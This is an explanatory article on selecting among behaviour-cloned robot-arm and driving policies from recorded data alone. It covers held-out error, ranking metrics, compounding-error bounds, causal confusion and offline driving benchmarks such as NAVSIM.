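# Choosing among imitation-learned policies without live testing

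## The problem: picking a policy from recorded data

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recorded examples of someone doing it. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and the agent can be a robot arm, a car, or a program that operates a computer by clicking on the screen. The recordings are called *demonstrations*, and each one is a sequence of observations together with the actions an expert took in response. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats every recorded moment as a separate prediction problem and trains the network to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. Mathematically, this is the same supervised learning that teaches a network to label photographs.

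Training usually produces dozens or hundreds of policies of uneven quality, and someone has to pick one. The natural way is to let each policy attempt the task and count its successes. Sometimes this is too dangerous, because a bad policy could injure somebody or break the equipment, and sometimes there is no way to run a trial. The choice then has to be based on existing recordings. These may not be enough, mainly because small mistakes grow once a policy acts on its own.

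### One arm, 700 candidates

For example, Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained policies for a low-cost robot arm to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The data were 225 demonstrations, in which a person steered the arm by remote control while two cameras and the joint sensors recorded. Cowling set 25 aside for scoring and trained the policies on the rest.

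Every training run leaves choices open. Cowling tried four network designs and training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. Most settings also had several random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order in which training examples arrive, so two runs that differ only in their seed give two different policies. Training can also stop at any point, so the software saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals. Three of the four designs alone came to 70 runs with ten checkpoints each, which makes 700 candidates for one arm and one ball.

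The test that counts is a *rollout*, a run in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A rollout in the real setting, with real consequences, is a *live test*, and the share of rollouts in which a policy completes the task is its *closed-loop success*. For Cowling's arm, one live test means setting out the balls, starting the policy from a rest pose, watching for up to 30 seconds and resetting everything by hand. Ten such tests pin down a success rate only to within about 15 percentage points either way. Ten for each of 700 checkpoints would be 7,000 tests, and at two minutes each that is more than 230 hours of somebody's time. (Cowling ran 930, on 82 checkpoints.)

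With a small arm and a ball, this is merely tedious. With bigger machines, it is riskier. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed attempt may break something or leave the robot partway through the job with no way to resume its plan. In *RACE*, a study of how to choose among checkpoints, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) cite both safety and expense as reasons not to run every candidate on real hardware. Testing a car on a public road is worse still, because it endangers people who never agreed to the test. For a policy that chooses drug doses, trained on the records of past patients, trial runs may be impossible. Nobody can treat those patients a second time, and trying a few hundred unvetted candidates on new patients would be indefensible.

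Apart from the cost of each test, live testing has the drawback that someone has to run the bad candidates to find the best one.

### Estimating one policy, ranking several

Estimating a policy's success rate and picking the best of several policies are different problems, and a method can do well at either one and badly at the other. If a simulator of the arm inflates every success rate by 20 points, it ranks the candidates perfectly, but a policy that fails three times in ten will appear to fail only once in ten. A method that estimates every policy's success rate to within 12 points is more precise than ten live tests would be, but it can still rank a 75% policy above an 85% one.

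Researchers who want to improve their policies mostly care about the ranking. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built simulated versions of two common robot set-ups. They wanted a policy that does better than another on the real robot to also do better in the simulator, and said they were not aiming for a one-to-one reproduction of real behaviour. Kim and colleagues similarly wanted a score, computed without any rollouts, whose ranking of the checkpoints agrees with their ranking by closed-loop success.

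Ranking policies is usually easier than estimating how well each one performs, and a ranking is enough when a few live tests can follow. Without live tests, a ranking can't show whether the top-ranked policy is good enough to use, since all the candidates may be bad. Someone deciding whether that policy should replace a human driver or a doctor's usual practice needs an estimate of its performance, or at least a trustworthy lower bound.

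### What the recordings contain

The measures an evaluator can compute depend on what the recordings contain, and the simplest measures need only *expert actions*. The evaluator keeps some demonstrations out of training, shows each candidate the recorded observations, and measures the *held-out error*, which is the gap between the action the candidate predicts and the action the expert took. Training software more often reports the *validation loss*, which is the training objective computed on the same held-out demonstrations. For some designs, the two quantities differ. A diffusion policy learns to produce actions by removing noise added to recorded ones, and its validation loss measures how well it removes that noise. Both measures require only demonstrations of the right task, recorded with the same cameras and sensors the policy will use. No hardware has to move, so there is no risk of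 breaking it. But choosing a policy this way assumes that if it matches the expert's action at each moment, in situations the expert encountered, it can also do the task.

Some recordings also carry *rewards or outcome labels*, such as whether the ball landed in the basket, the patient survived or the player scored. The person or program that produced the recordings, expert or not, is the *behaviour policy*, and the candidate under study is the *target policy*. An *off-policy estimator* is a formula or fitted model that uses the behaviour policy's record to estimate the return (total reward) that the target policy would have earned. Some estimators learn to predict future reward from a situation and an action, while others reweight the logged runs by how likely the target policy was to act that way (importance sampling). Besides labels, the log needs *coverage*, meaning that it contains the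 situations and actions the target policy would produce, because no formula can recover the result of an action that nobody took. Importance sampling also needs the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. A program can log this probability, but someone must estimate it for a human demonstrator. Expert demonstrations make poor material for these estimators because nearly every run succeeds and the runs tend to follow much the same path.

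The remaining option is a *surrogate environment*, a simulator or learned model that stands in for the real setting. The surrogate computes what the candidate would see after each action, so it can show the consequences of the candidate's mistakes, which a fixed recording cannot. But the surrogate must respond as the real setting would. Li and colleagues identify two ways a simulated arm can differ from a real one. The same command may move it differently, or its camera images may look unlike the ones the policy learned from. To reduce the first difference, they replay commands from recorded demonstrations in the simulator and tune its controller until the simulated arm traces the recorded path. Kim and colleagues add that building or adapting a surrogate can take further data and computation, which partly defeats the purpose if data are scarce.

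### Measuring how well a score selects

To test any of these methods, a researcher needs a set of candidate policies whose real success rates are known and a way to compare the method's ranking with the true one. Several measures are used for this comparison, and they can disagree sharply.

Take five policies for the arm with true success rates of 90, 80, 60, 40 and 10%. A score places the 60% policy first and keeps the others in the right order, so that its list runs 60, 90, 80, 40, 10. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) measures the agreement between two orderings on a scale from −1, for a complete reversal, to +1, for a perfect match. With *n* candidates and no ties, if *d* is the difference between a candidate's true place and its place by score, then

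ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The 90% and 80% policies each slip one place and the 60% policy rises two, so the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Despite this fairly high correlation, anyone who relies on this score picks a policy that succeeds 60% of the time when a 90% one was on the list. *Selection regret*, the performance of the best candidate minus that of the candidate picked, is 30 points.

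Li and colleagues had a different objection to rank correlation, which is that it ignores how far apart the policies are. Swapping two practically equal policies counts as much as swapping a good one and a poor one. They proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, instead. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in true success rate between that policy and any other that the score puts in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, and lower is better. In the example, the largest gap is 0.30 for the 90% policy, 0.20 for the 80% policy, 0.30 for the 60% policy and zero for the other two, so the MMRV is 0.80/5 = 0.16.

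A few other orderings of the same five policies show how far the measures can part company:

| Order by score (true success rates, %) | Rank correlation | Selection regret | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 80, 40, 10 | 0.70 | 30 points | 0.16 |
| 90, 40, 80, 60, 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80, 90, 60, 40, 10 | 0.90 | 10 points | 0.04 |
| 90, 80, 60, 10, 40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 |

The top two rows have the same rank correlation, but one has a regret of 30 points and the other has zero. MMRV is even better for the row with the higher regret, because it averages over the whole list, while a user deploys only the top policy. Regret is therefore the most relevant of the three metrics for choosing which policy to run. It is also the noisiest. Choosing by a worthless score still picks the best of five candidates one time in five by luck, so the regret from a single set of candidates means little.

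Some studies report the Pearson correlation instead, which measures how closely the scores and the true success rates fall on a straight line. Li and colleagues argue against relying on it alone because it penalises a score that orders every policy correctly but along a curve, and because it varies widely when the candidates perform about equally well. Near-equal candidates are a problem for other measures too, because the "true" success rates are themselves estimated from live tests, often only ten per policy. With 15 points of uncertainty on each rate, part of any apparent misranking may come from errors in the rates rather than in the scores.

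A user who can run a couple of live tests is in a much better position than the regret column indicates. In the top row, the two highest-scored policies are the 60% and the 90% policy, and enough rollouts of each on the robot would show which is better. Kim and colleagues intend their score for this kind of shortlisting. Without live tests, the user has to rely on the highest-scored policy being the right choice.

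### How one mistake becomes thirty-seven

Held-out error is the obvious score to start from, but it has a weakness that more held-out data cannot fix. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game from images of the screen. The car came off the track three or four times a lap, although the usual causes of failure were absent. The simple linear model was adequate to the task, the error on held-out driving was close to the error on the training data, and a very large training set made no difference.

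*Covariate shift* caused the failure. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mismatch between the data a model meets in training and the data it meets in deployment. In most of machine learning the mismatch has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but in behaviour cloning the policy itself causes it. A small steering error moves the car off the centre of the road, so the next image looks a little different from anything in the demonstrations. The policy is more likely to err on an unfamiliar image, and so the car drifts further. The human driver never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of how to come back.

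Suppose the arm makes 100 decisions per attempt, and its policy picks the wrong action 1% of the time in situations the expert visited. Held-out scoring steps through the expert's recording, so the observation at step 13 comes from the file no matter what the policy predicts at step 12. The expected number of mistakes per attempt is therefore 100 × 0.01, or one.

Now let the policy act, and consider two extremes. One policy recovers at once: a wrong action costs it a single step, after which it is back on the expert's path. It spends about one step per attempt off course. The other never recovers. After its first wrong action everything it sees is strange, and it stays lost until time runs out. Such a policy is still on course after *t* steps with probability 0.99^*t*, so the expected number of steps it spends off course is

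Σ (1 − 0.99^*t*) for *t* = 1 to 100, which is about 37.

Both policies have a held-out error of exactly 1%. With more held-out demonstrations, the evaluator could measure that error more precisely but still couldn't tell them apart, because the policies differ only in situations that the demonstrations do not contain. The difference in time spent off course also grows with the length of the task. Over 200 steps, the policy that recovers spends two steps off course, and the one that never recovers spends about 114.

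In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the general form of this result, a penalty that grows with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate over the situations the expert visits.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy sees what the expert would have seen. The chance that the first mistake falls on a given step is therefore no more than the policy's held-out error rate at that step.
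2. Adding these chances up, the probability that the policy has made a mistake by any given step is at most *T*ε.
3. Before the mistake the policy pays the same costs as the expert. Afterwards it pays at most 1 more per step. So its expected extra cost at any one step is at most *T*ε.
4. There are *T* steps, which gives *J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε, where *J* is the expected total cost, π the policy and π\* the expert.

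For the arm, *T*²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is every step of the attempt, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is a worst-case bound, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the total error does grow quadratically with *T*. For one of them, a sequence-prediction problem, the quoted formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at a 1% error rate.

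Ross and colleagues also give a more favorable bound. Suppose the expert could take over after any wrong action and finish the task at an extra cost of at most *u*. Then *J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε. Where mistakes are easy to correct, *u* is a small constant, and the bound on the added cost grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. But ε is now the policy's error rate in the situations *the policy itself* brings about, and measuring it requires running the policy and asking an expert for the right action at each point. Their training method, DAgger, repeatedly runs the current policy, has the expert label the situations it got into, adds those to the data, and retrains. In Bagnell's driving game, it reduced failures to nearly none per lap with the same number of expert examples. DAgger depends on running the partly trained policy, which an evaluator without live tests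 cannot do.

Bagnell says *T* is best read as an effective horizon, the length of time for which one mistake can keep doing damage. The effective horizon is short if an arm drops a ball it can pick up again, however many decisions the arm makes, but it lasts until the end of the attempt if the arm knocks the ball off the table.

### What makes it better or worse

The square of *T* is an upper bound, and many behaviour-cloned policies work well. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain that how well a policy does depends on whether the network can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert's recordings include, at least occasionally, every situation the learner will reach.

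If the network can represent the expert, more data drives ε towards zero, and even a quadratic multiple of almost nothing is almost nothing. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime. They found that the benchmarks then common in imitation-learning research all belonged to it, and that plain behaviour cloning did excellently on them. (A selection method that shines on such benchmarks has therefore not yet met the difficulty.) In the hard regime the network cannot represent the expert, and there are situations the expert never visits at all. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case, unless someone goes back to the expert for more labels. Between the two lies what they name the Goldilocks regime. Here too the network falls short of the expert, but the recordings touch everything the learner will meet, so that the learner visits no situation more than *C* times as often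 as the expert did. Behaviour cloning then satisfies

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + min(*TCu*ε, *T*²ε).

With *T* = 100, ε = 0.01, *u* = 1 and *C* = 5, the extra cost is at most 5 steps instead of 100. *C* measures coverage and is specific to each candidate, so two checkpoints with the same held-out error can have very different values of *C*. Finding those values requires knowing where each policy goes when it acts, which Spencer and colleagues determine in a simulator.

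Their driving example shows how the same learned rule can give a candidate both a low held-out error and a bad *C*. A policy that receives its own previous action as an input soon learns that a driver who is braking now will almost certainly be braking a fraction of a second later. That rule is right nearly every time on recorded data, but when the policy controls the car, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the next input, which leads to more braking, and the car stays where it is.

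According to Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, the network is often unable to represent the expert, frequently for physical reasons. A human driver can read a hand gesture at a junction that the car's sensors cannot make out, and a gripper without a sense of touch cannot feel a peg slide into its hole as a person can. Neither more data nor a better algorithm removes this kind of error. The learner must therefore make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that only interaction with the environment can show which ones are serious.

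The theory is more encouraging for tasks with a finite set of actions, such as moves on a chessboard or words in a sentence. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that the length of the task may do no harm at all if training minimises the *log loss*. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action, so it is very large when that probability is close to zero. Because probabilities multiply along a run, the losses for the single steps add up to the loss for the whole recording. If the expert acts consistently and that sum is small, the policy reproduces the expert's entire run with high probability and seldom has to recover from a mistake.

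The result assumes a network that can represent the expert. Without that assumption, errors can grow with length again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that this growth is avoidable in principle, but that there is a fundamental limit to how much of it any computationally efficient algorithm can remove. Foster's result helps even less with selection, because it concerns how good a policy training can produce. The two policies with a 1% error rate over 100 steps remain as hard to tell apart as before.

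A robot arm's joint commands are real numbers, and no policy ever matches the expert's numbers exactly. An error rate such as "wrong 1% of the time" therefore makes no sense, because the policy is slightly wrong all the time. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that these slight errors can grow even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In some such problems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone, whatever the training method, does worse in execution than on the expert's data by a factor that grows *exponentially* with the number of steps.

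Their proof uses demonstrations that fit two different systems, each with its own expert. The corrections that stabilise one system would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert well. Any policy that imitates well amplifies its own errors in one of the two systems. In their simulation of a system of this kind, plain behaviour cloning went badly wrong, and sending no commands, or random ones, ended up beating every learned policy.

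In these constructed cases, plain behaviour cloning avoids the blow-up if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough to include a range of small deviations. More elaborate policies can avoid it too. In the simulation, diffusion policies, whose randomness varies with the situation, did better, and *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions before it observes again, improved results further. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids the blow-up in every case. Two network designs with the same held-out error may therefore fail to very different degrees when they are run, so comparing held-out errors across designs is less reliable than comparing them within one design.

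Researchers still disagree about why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the worst-case growth at 2^*H* for a task of *H* steps, and at roughly (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*) for a policy that predicts *k* actions at a time and fits the demonstrator well over the whole chunk. For 20 steps and chunks of five, the factor is about 1,300 instead of about a million. But a policy that acts on an old observation gets the same reduction, so the reduction is not specific to chunking.

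These are worst-case results, and compounding error may be less severe in ordinary robot learning. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports experiments on how many actions a policy should execute before it observes its surroundings again. Measures that reduce compounding error, such as human corrections of the policy's own rollouts, changed the best number only modestly, which suggests that compounding error is not the main reason to execute many actions at a time. The best number depended more on whether the expert chose actions based on the current situation alone or also on earlier events. Compounding error had a significant effect only with the smallest data set, 100 demonstrations, where even policies that imitated an expert who used only the current situation did best by executing four actions at a time.

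## Driving models: prediction error against driving quality

A bad driving policy can kill someone during a live test, so driving researchers had good reason to find out early how far they could trust a low error on held-out data. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving policies, scored them on recorded driving, and then tested them in CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic and changeable weather. Success in CARLA stands in for real-world success here.

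### Forty-five steering models

Each policy was a neural network that took in a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and predicted a steering angle. An automated expert with access to the exact position of everything in the simulated town supplied the demonstrations and controlled the throttle and brake. The policies differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the cameras that recorded it, the depth of the network, the training loss and several other settings. Codevilla and colleagues tested checkpoints from 11 points in each training run, with 25 trips to a goal per test. The correlations below come from a town and weather absent from the training data.

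The table compares six held-out scores. In the formulas, *a* is the expert's steering angle, *â* the policy's, *v* the car's speed and *n* the number of recorded frames. The last column gives the absolute Pearson correlation between each score and the share of trips completed.

| Score | Formula | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (1/*n*) Σ (*a* − *â*)² | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | (1/*n*) Σ ∣*a* − *â*∣ | 0.61 |
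| Speed-weighted absolute error | (1/*n*) Σ ∣*a* − *â*∣ *v* | no improvement |
| Cumulative speed-weighted error | (1/*n*) Σ ∣sum of (*a* − *â*)*v* over the next *T* steps∣ | no improvement |
| Quantised classification error | share of frames where *a* and *â* fall in different classes (left, straight, right) | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error | share of frames where ∣*a* − *â*∣ ≥ α∣*a*∣ | 0.64 |

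Squared error had the weakest correlation with driving success, at 0.39, although most of the training runs minimised it. A straight line through the data therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in success. The thresholded relative error ignores small steering errors in a sharp turn but counts nearly any error on a straight road, where the expert's steering angle is close to zero. The small differences among the better scores mean little, because Codevilla and colleagues computed each correlation on the half of the candidates that did best by that score, so the correlations were not measured on the same set.

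Changing the held-out recordings helped more than changing the error formula. When the recordings included stretches where software had nudged the steering and the expert had corrected it, the correlation for plain squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. With images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right, it reached 0.77. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that the right-hand camera captures roughly the view from a car that had swung to the right, so the correct label for its image is a turn to the left. Both kinds of data contain situations slightly off the expert's path, which ordinary demonstrations lack. Side cameras don't require nudging the steering, which Tampuu and colleagues warn may be too dangerous on a real road.

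Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether the version with the best held-out score was the best driver, across six training settings in each of two towns. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12 cases, and the version with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best in 10. Each case had only two to four versions, so a random pick would have been right in almost 5 of the 12 on average. The success rates they list give a mean selection regret of about 9 points for a random pick, 7 for squared error and 2 for thresholded relative error. Squared error therefore barely beat chance, though these figures are rough because each success rate comes from 25 trips and is accurate only to within about 10 points.

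Both scores ranked one pair of policies in the wrong order, despite a large difference in driving quality. In the unfamiliar town, a policy trained on data balanced across steering angles completed 56% of its trips, while one trained on unbalanced data completed 36%. The second policy scored better on both measures, by less than 2%.

### Why equal errors drive differently

Averaging the errors throws away their direction and their order. Suppose each steering error moves a car one centimetre sideways, ten times a second. If the errors always point left, the car is a metre off its line after ten seconds. If each is equally likely to point left or right, they mostly cancel, and the typical drift is ten centimetres. The two policies have the same squared error and the same absolute error. (A real steering error turns the car instead of sliding it sideways, so both drifts grow faster, but the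 steady bias still carries the car about nine times as far.)

The cumulative error in the table is meant to capture this difference, since it adds up signed errors before taking the absolute value. Codevilla and colleagues were surprised that it did no better. One possible reason is that the errors are still measured on the expert's recording, so the metric cannot distinguish a biased policy that would correct its drift from one that would not.

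They also looked closely at two policies with similar prediction error. Both often strayed from the expert's steering, and their curves showed no obvious difference except that one policy made a large error in a turn. A single badly timed turn hardly changes an average over thousands of frames, but that policy crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other policy completed most of its trips.

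Real recordings hide such mistakes in the same way. Codevilla and colleagues rescored three existing networks on 1,816 dashboard-camera videos, where the task was to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. On straight driving, the weakest network was right 90.0% of the time and the strongest 90.4%. On turns, the figures were 32.4% and 50.7%. Accuracy on straight driving therefore barely distinguishes the networks, though the comparison cannot show which would drive best because none of them was tested at driving.

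### Better predictors that drive worse

A worse driver can also get a better held-out score. This happens when a policy learns a shortcut that predicts the expert's action very well but is unrelated to the expert's reason for it.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. In the recordings this rule is almost always right, and it is just as accurate on held-out recordings, because the same driver produced the same link between light and pedal. On the road, the policy has to brake before the light can come on, and so it doesn't brake for the pedestrian. An identical network with the dashboard masked out learns to respond to the pedestrian and drives well. de Haan and colleagues call the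 failure *causal misidentification*; most later work says *causal confusion*.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" produces the effect deliberately by drawing the player's previous action as a small symbol on the screen of some Atari games. In Pong, the policy that saw the symbol had a lower validation loss but scored lower in play. The paper also reproduces figures from a driving experiment by D. Wang and others in Grand Theft Auto V. The policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than the policy without it, with a perplexity (average surprise at the expert's action) of 0.834 against 0.989. Anyone choosing by perplexity would have picked it, even though it covered little more than half the distance of the other policy and had about twice as many collisions.

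With *n* input features, the expert might have relied on any of 2^*n* subsets. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work from any subset, then identify the right subset either by running the resulting policies or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. An evaluator who has only the recordings cannot use either method.

The most common shortcut is the expert's own previous action. The braking policy that Spencer and colleagues describe received this action as an input, but a policy can also infer it from several recent camera frames. Engineers often supply these frames because a single frame does not show how fast other cars are moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy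 that repeats the driver's last action gets every frame right except the one in which the driver switches pedals. If the recording has 300 frames of waiting and 100 of driving, the policy's error rate is 0.25%, but in a live test the car never leaves the light.

Wen and colleagues experimented on six simulated robots rather than cars. In all six, a cloned policy's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was, by a factor of about three in one task and nearly forty in another. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's earned a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones of a running robot never started to move. But using this measure to choose among policies requires recordings of them in action.

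A related failure appears when the policy receives the car's speed as an input. Most stationary cars in a recording are still stationary a moment later, so the policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Codevilla and other colleagues, calls this the *inertia problem* and reports it in realistic simulated traffic. It also reports that more data can make driving worse. Most extra hours of ordinary driving repeat a few simple behaviours, so rare reactions make up a shrinking share of the training data.

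Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some attribute them to covariate shift driven by feedback, and that no specific fix for one failure has been shown to work on another. The disagreement matters little for selection, because the held-out error stays low under either explanation. The examples suggest an easy partial check, scoring only the frames where the expert's action changes. The policy that copies the last action gets all of those frames wrong, and the one that brakes only when the brake light is on misses the start of every braking manoeuvre. But the check can't show what a policy does once it has left the expert's path.

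### Harder routes and uncertain frames

The 2018 correlations came from fairly easy driving in two simple towns, where the policies controlled only the steering and the only outcome was success or failure. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured the correlations again in CARLA, using 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres and policies that also controlled speed. Their main outcome was the *driving score*, which multiplies the share of a route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences, and averages the product over all routes.

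Across 82 policies, the two best scores from 2018 predicted driving quality less well than before. The correlation with the driving score was 0.56 for thresholded relative error and 0.22 for quantised classification error. The best existing score tested reached 0.61. The studies used different policies and outcomes, so part of the drop may come from the change in outcome measure, but a score that does well on easy routes evidently may not do well on hard ones.

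Aich and colleagues reasoned that policies go wrong in live driving where they are unsure, and that errors in those frames should therefore count for more. They estimate uncertainty with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network. Running the network *K* times on the same frame gives *K* predictions, and their variance *u* is large if the predictions disagree. The uncertainty-weighted error is then

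UWE = Σ β_*t* · E[*u*^γ · *L*_*t*(*a*, *â*)],

where each *L*_*t* is an ordinary error such as the squared or absolute error, E is the average over recorded frames, γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights β_*t* set the mix of errors. A large error in a frame where the *K* predictions agree adds little, and the same error in a frame where they scatter adds a lot.

This score reached a correlation of 0.69, and 0.80 when several separately trained networks replaced dropout as the source of *u*. But Aich and colleagues call the β weights "optimized" and do not say for what or on which data, and they do not describe testing the finished formula on a separate set of policies. If they fitted the weights to the driving scores of the same 82 policies, part of the 0.69 comes from that fitting, and an evaluator without rollouts could not set the weights that way.

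The choice of candidates also made the task easier than a real selection would be. To widen the range of quality, Aich and colleagues ran some policies with 10 to 30% dropout during the driving test. Telling these damaged policies from intact ones is easier than ranking several good ones.

In another check, they took *u* from one fixed policy and used it to score every candidate. The correlation was 0.67 when that policy had been trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and 0.73 when it had been trained for 40, about the same as before. The weights may therefore work mainly by marking frames that are difficult for any policy. If so, an evaluator could mark the frames once and reuse the marks for every candidate.

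Aich and colleagues also tested two small robot vehicles outside simulation, using a simpler score, the uncertainty-weighted error of steering and throttle, which has no β to fit. On short indoor courses with traffic lights and moving toys, this error correlated most strongly with all five driving outcomes they measured. On a longer outdoor route with turns and pedestrians, it was best at predicting success but came second to the unweighted error at predicting the driving score. Uncertainty weighting therefore looks useful, but not reliably so. They leave tests on full-sized cars to future work.

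### Scoring a plan by a short simulation

Most current driving policies output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. The usual held-out score for a path is the *displacement error*, the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's positions. A safe plan can score badly because it differs from what the human did, for example by passing an obstacle on the right when the human passed it on the left. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

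*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that asks instead what would happen if the car followed the plan. The policy sees real recorded sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple model of a car then follows the path on an overhead map, while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The policy gets no further images, so nothing has to be rendered, and the other drivers do not react to the car. For each scene, the benchmark computes

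PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is its progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and C is 0 if the ride is too rough. Causing a single collision with another road user therefore reduces the score for the scene to 0, while caution lowers it much less. A car that stays put, safely and smoothly, still gets 7/12, or 0.58.

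The choice of scenes matters as much as the scoring formula, because no formula can separate good policies from useless ones on recordings of mostly uneventful driving. On the unfiltered recordings, a policy that holds its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for the human drivers. After scenes that this policy could handle were removed, along with scenes where even the human's path scored badly, the policy scored 22 and the human drivers 95.

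*NAVSIM* compared the score with closed-loop simulation for 37 rule-based planners and 114 learned ones. For every type of planner, the score tracked driving quality better than a displacement-based score did. The simulator could not produce camera images, so the planners received the true positions of everything around them. The result therefore supports using the score to evaluate planning, but does not show how well it works for policies that must also interpret camera images.

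### Eight driving systems and twenty checkpoints

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems that do drive from sensor data. Eight had both a full set of NAVSIM scores and a driving score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes on which other traffic reacts. All NAVSIM figures below are percentages.

| System | NAVSIM score | Progress | No collision | Bench2Drive driving score |
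|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90. Progress alone reaches 0.83, and the collision score only 0.45, perhaps because all eight systems avoid collisions in about 98% of scenes or more and there is little left to rank. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report −0.36, from seven systems under a stricter scoring protocol. A good error measure *should* correlate negatively with driving quality, so the sign is right, but the relation is too weak to distinguish from chance. (The seven pairs of values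 they print actually give −0.14.)

An agreement of 0.90 is impressive, but it is based on only eight systems. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 0.98, and the interval for the collision score, about −0.4 to 0.9, overlaps most of that range. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest systems, which are at the bottom of both rankings. Among the top five, the rank correlation is 0.60. Wang and colleagues found that several simpler formulas, including adding progress to DAC, also give exactly 0.90, which suggests that eight systems are too few to distinguish between formulas.

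Choosing the model with the best NAVSIM score would select DriveSuprim, with a selection regret of about 6 points of driving score. Repeated runs of the same model on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points, so this inversion may be noise. SafeDrive's fall from third place to fifth is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues attribute it to excessive caution, which they say the simulator penalises as slow driving. But in their own data, SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both have higher driving scores. The protocol behind those driving scores also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

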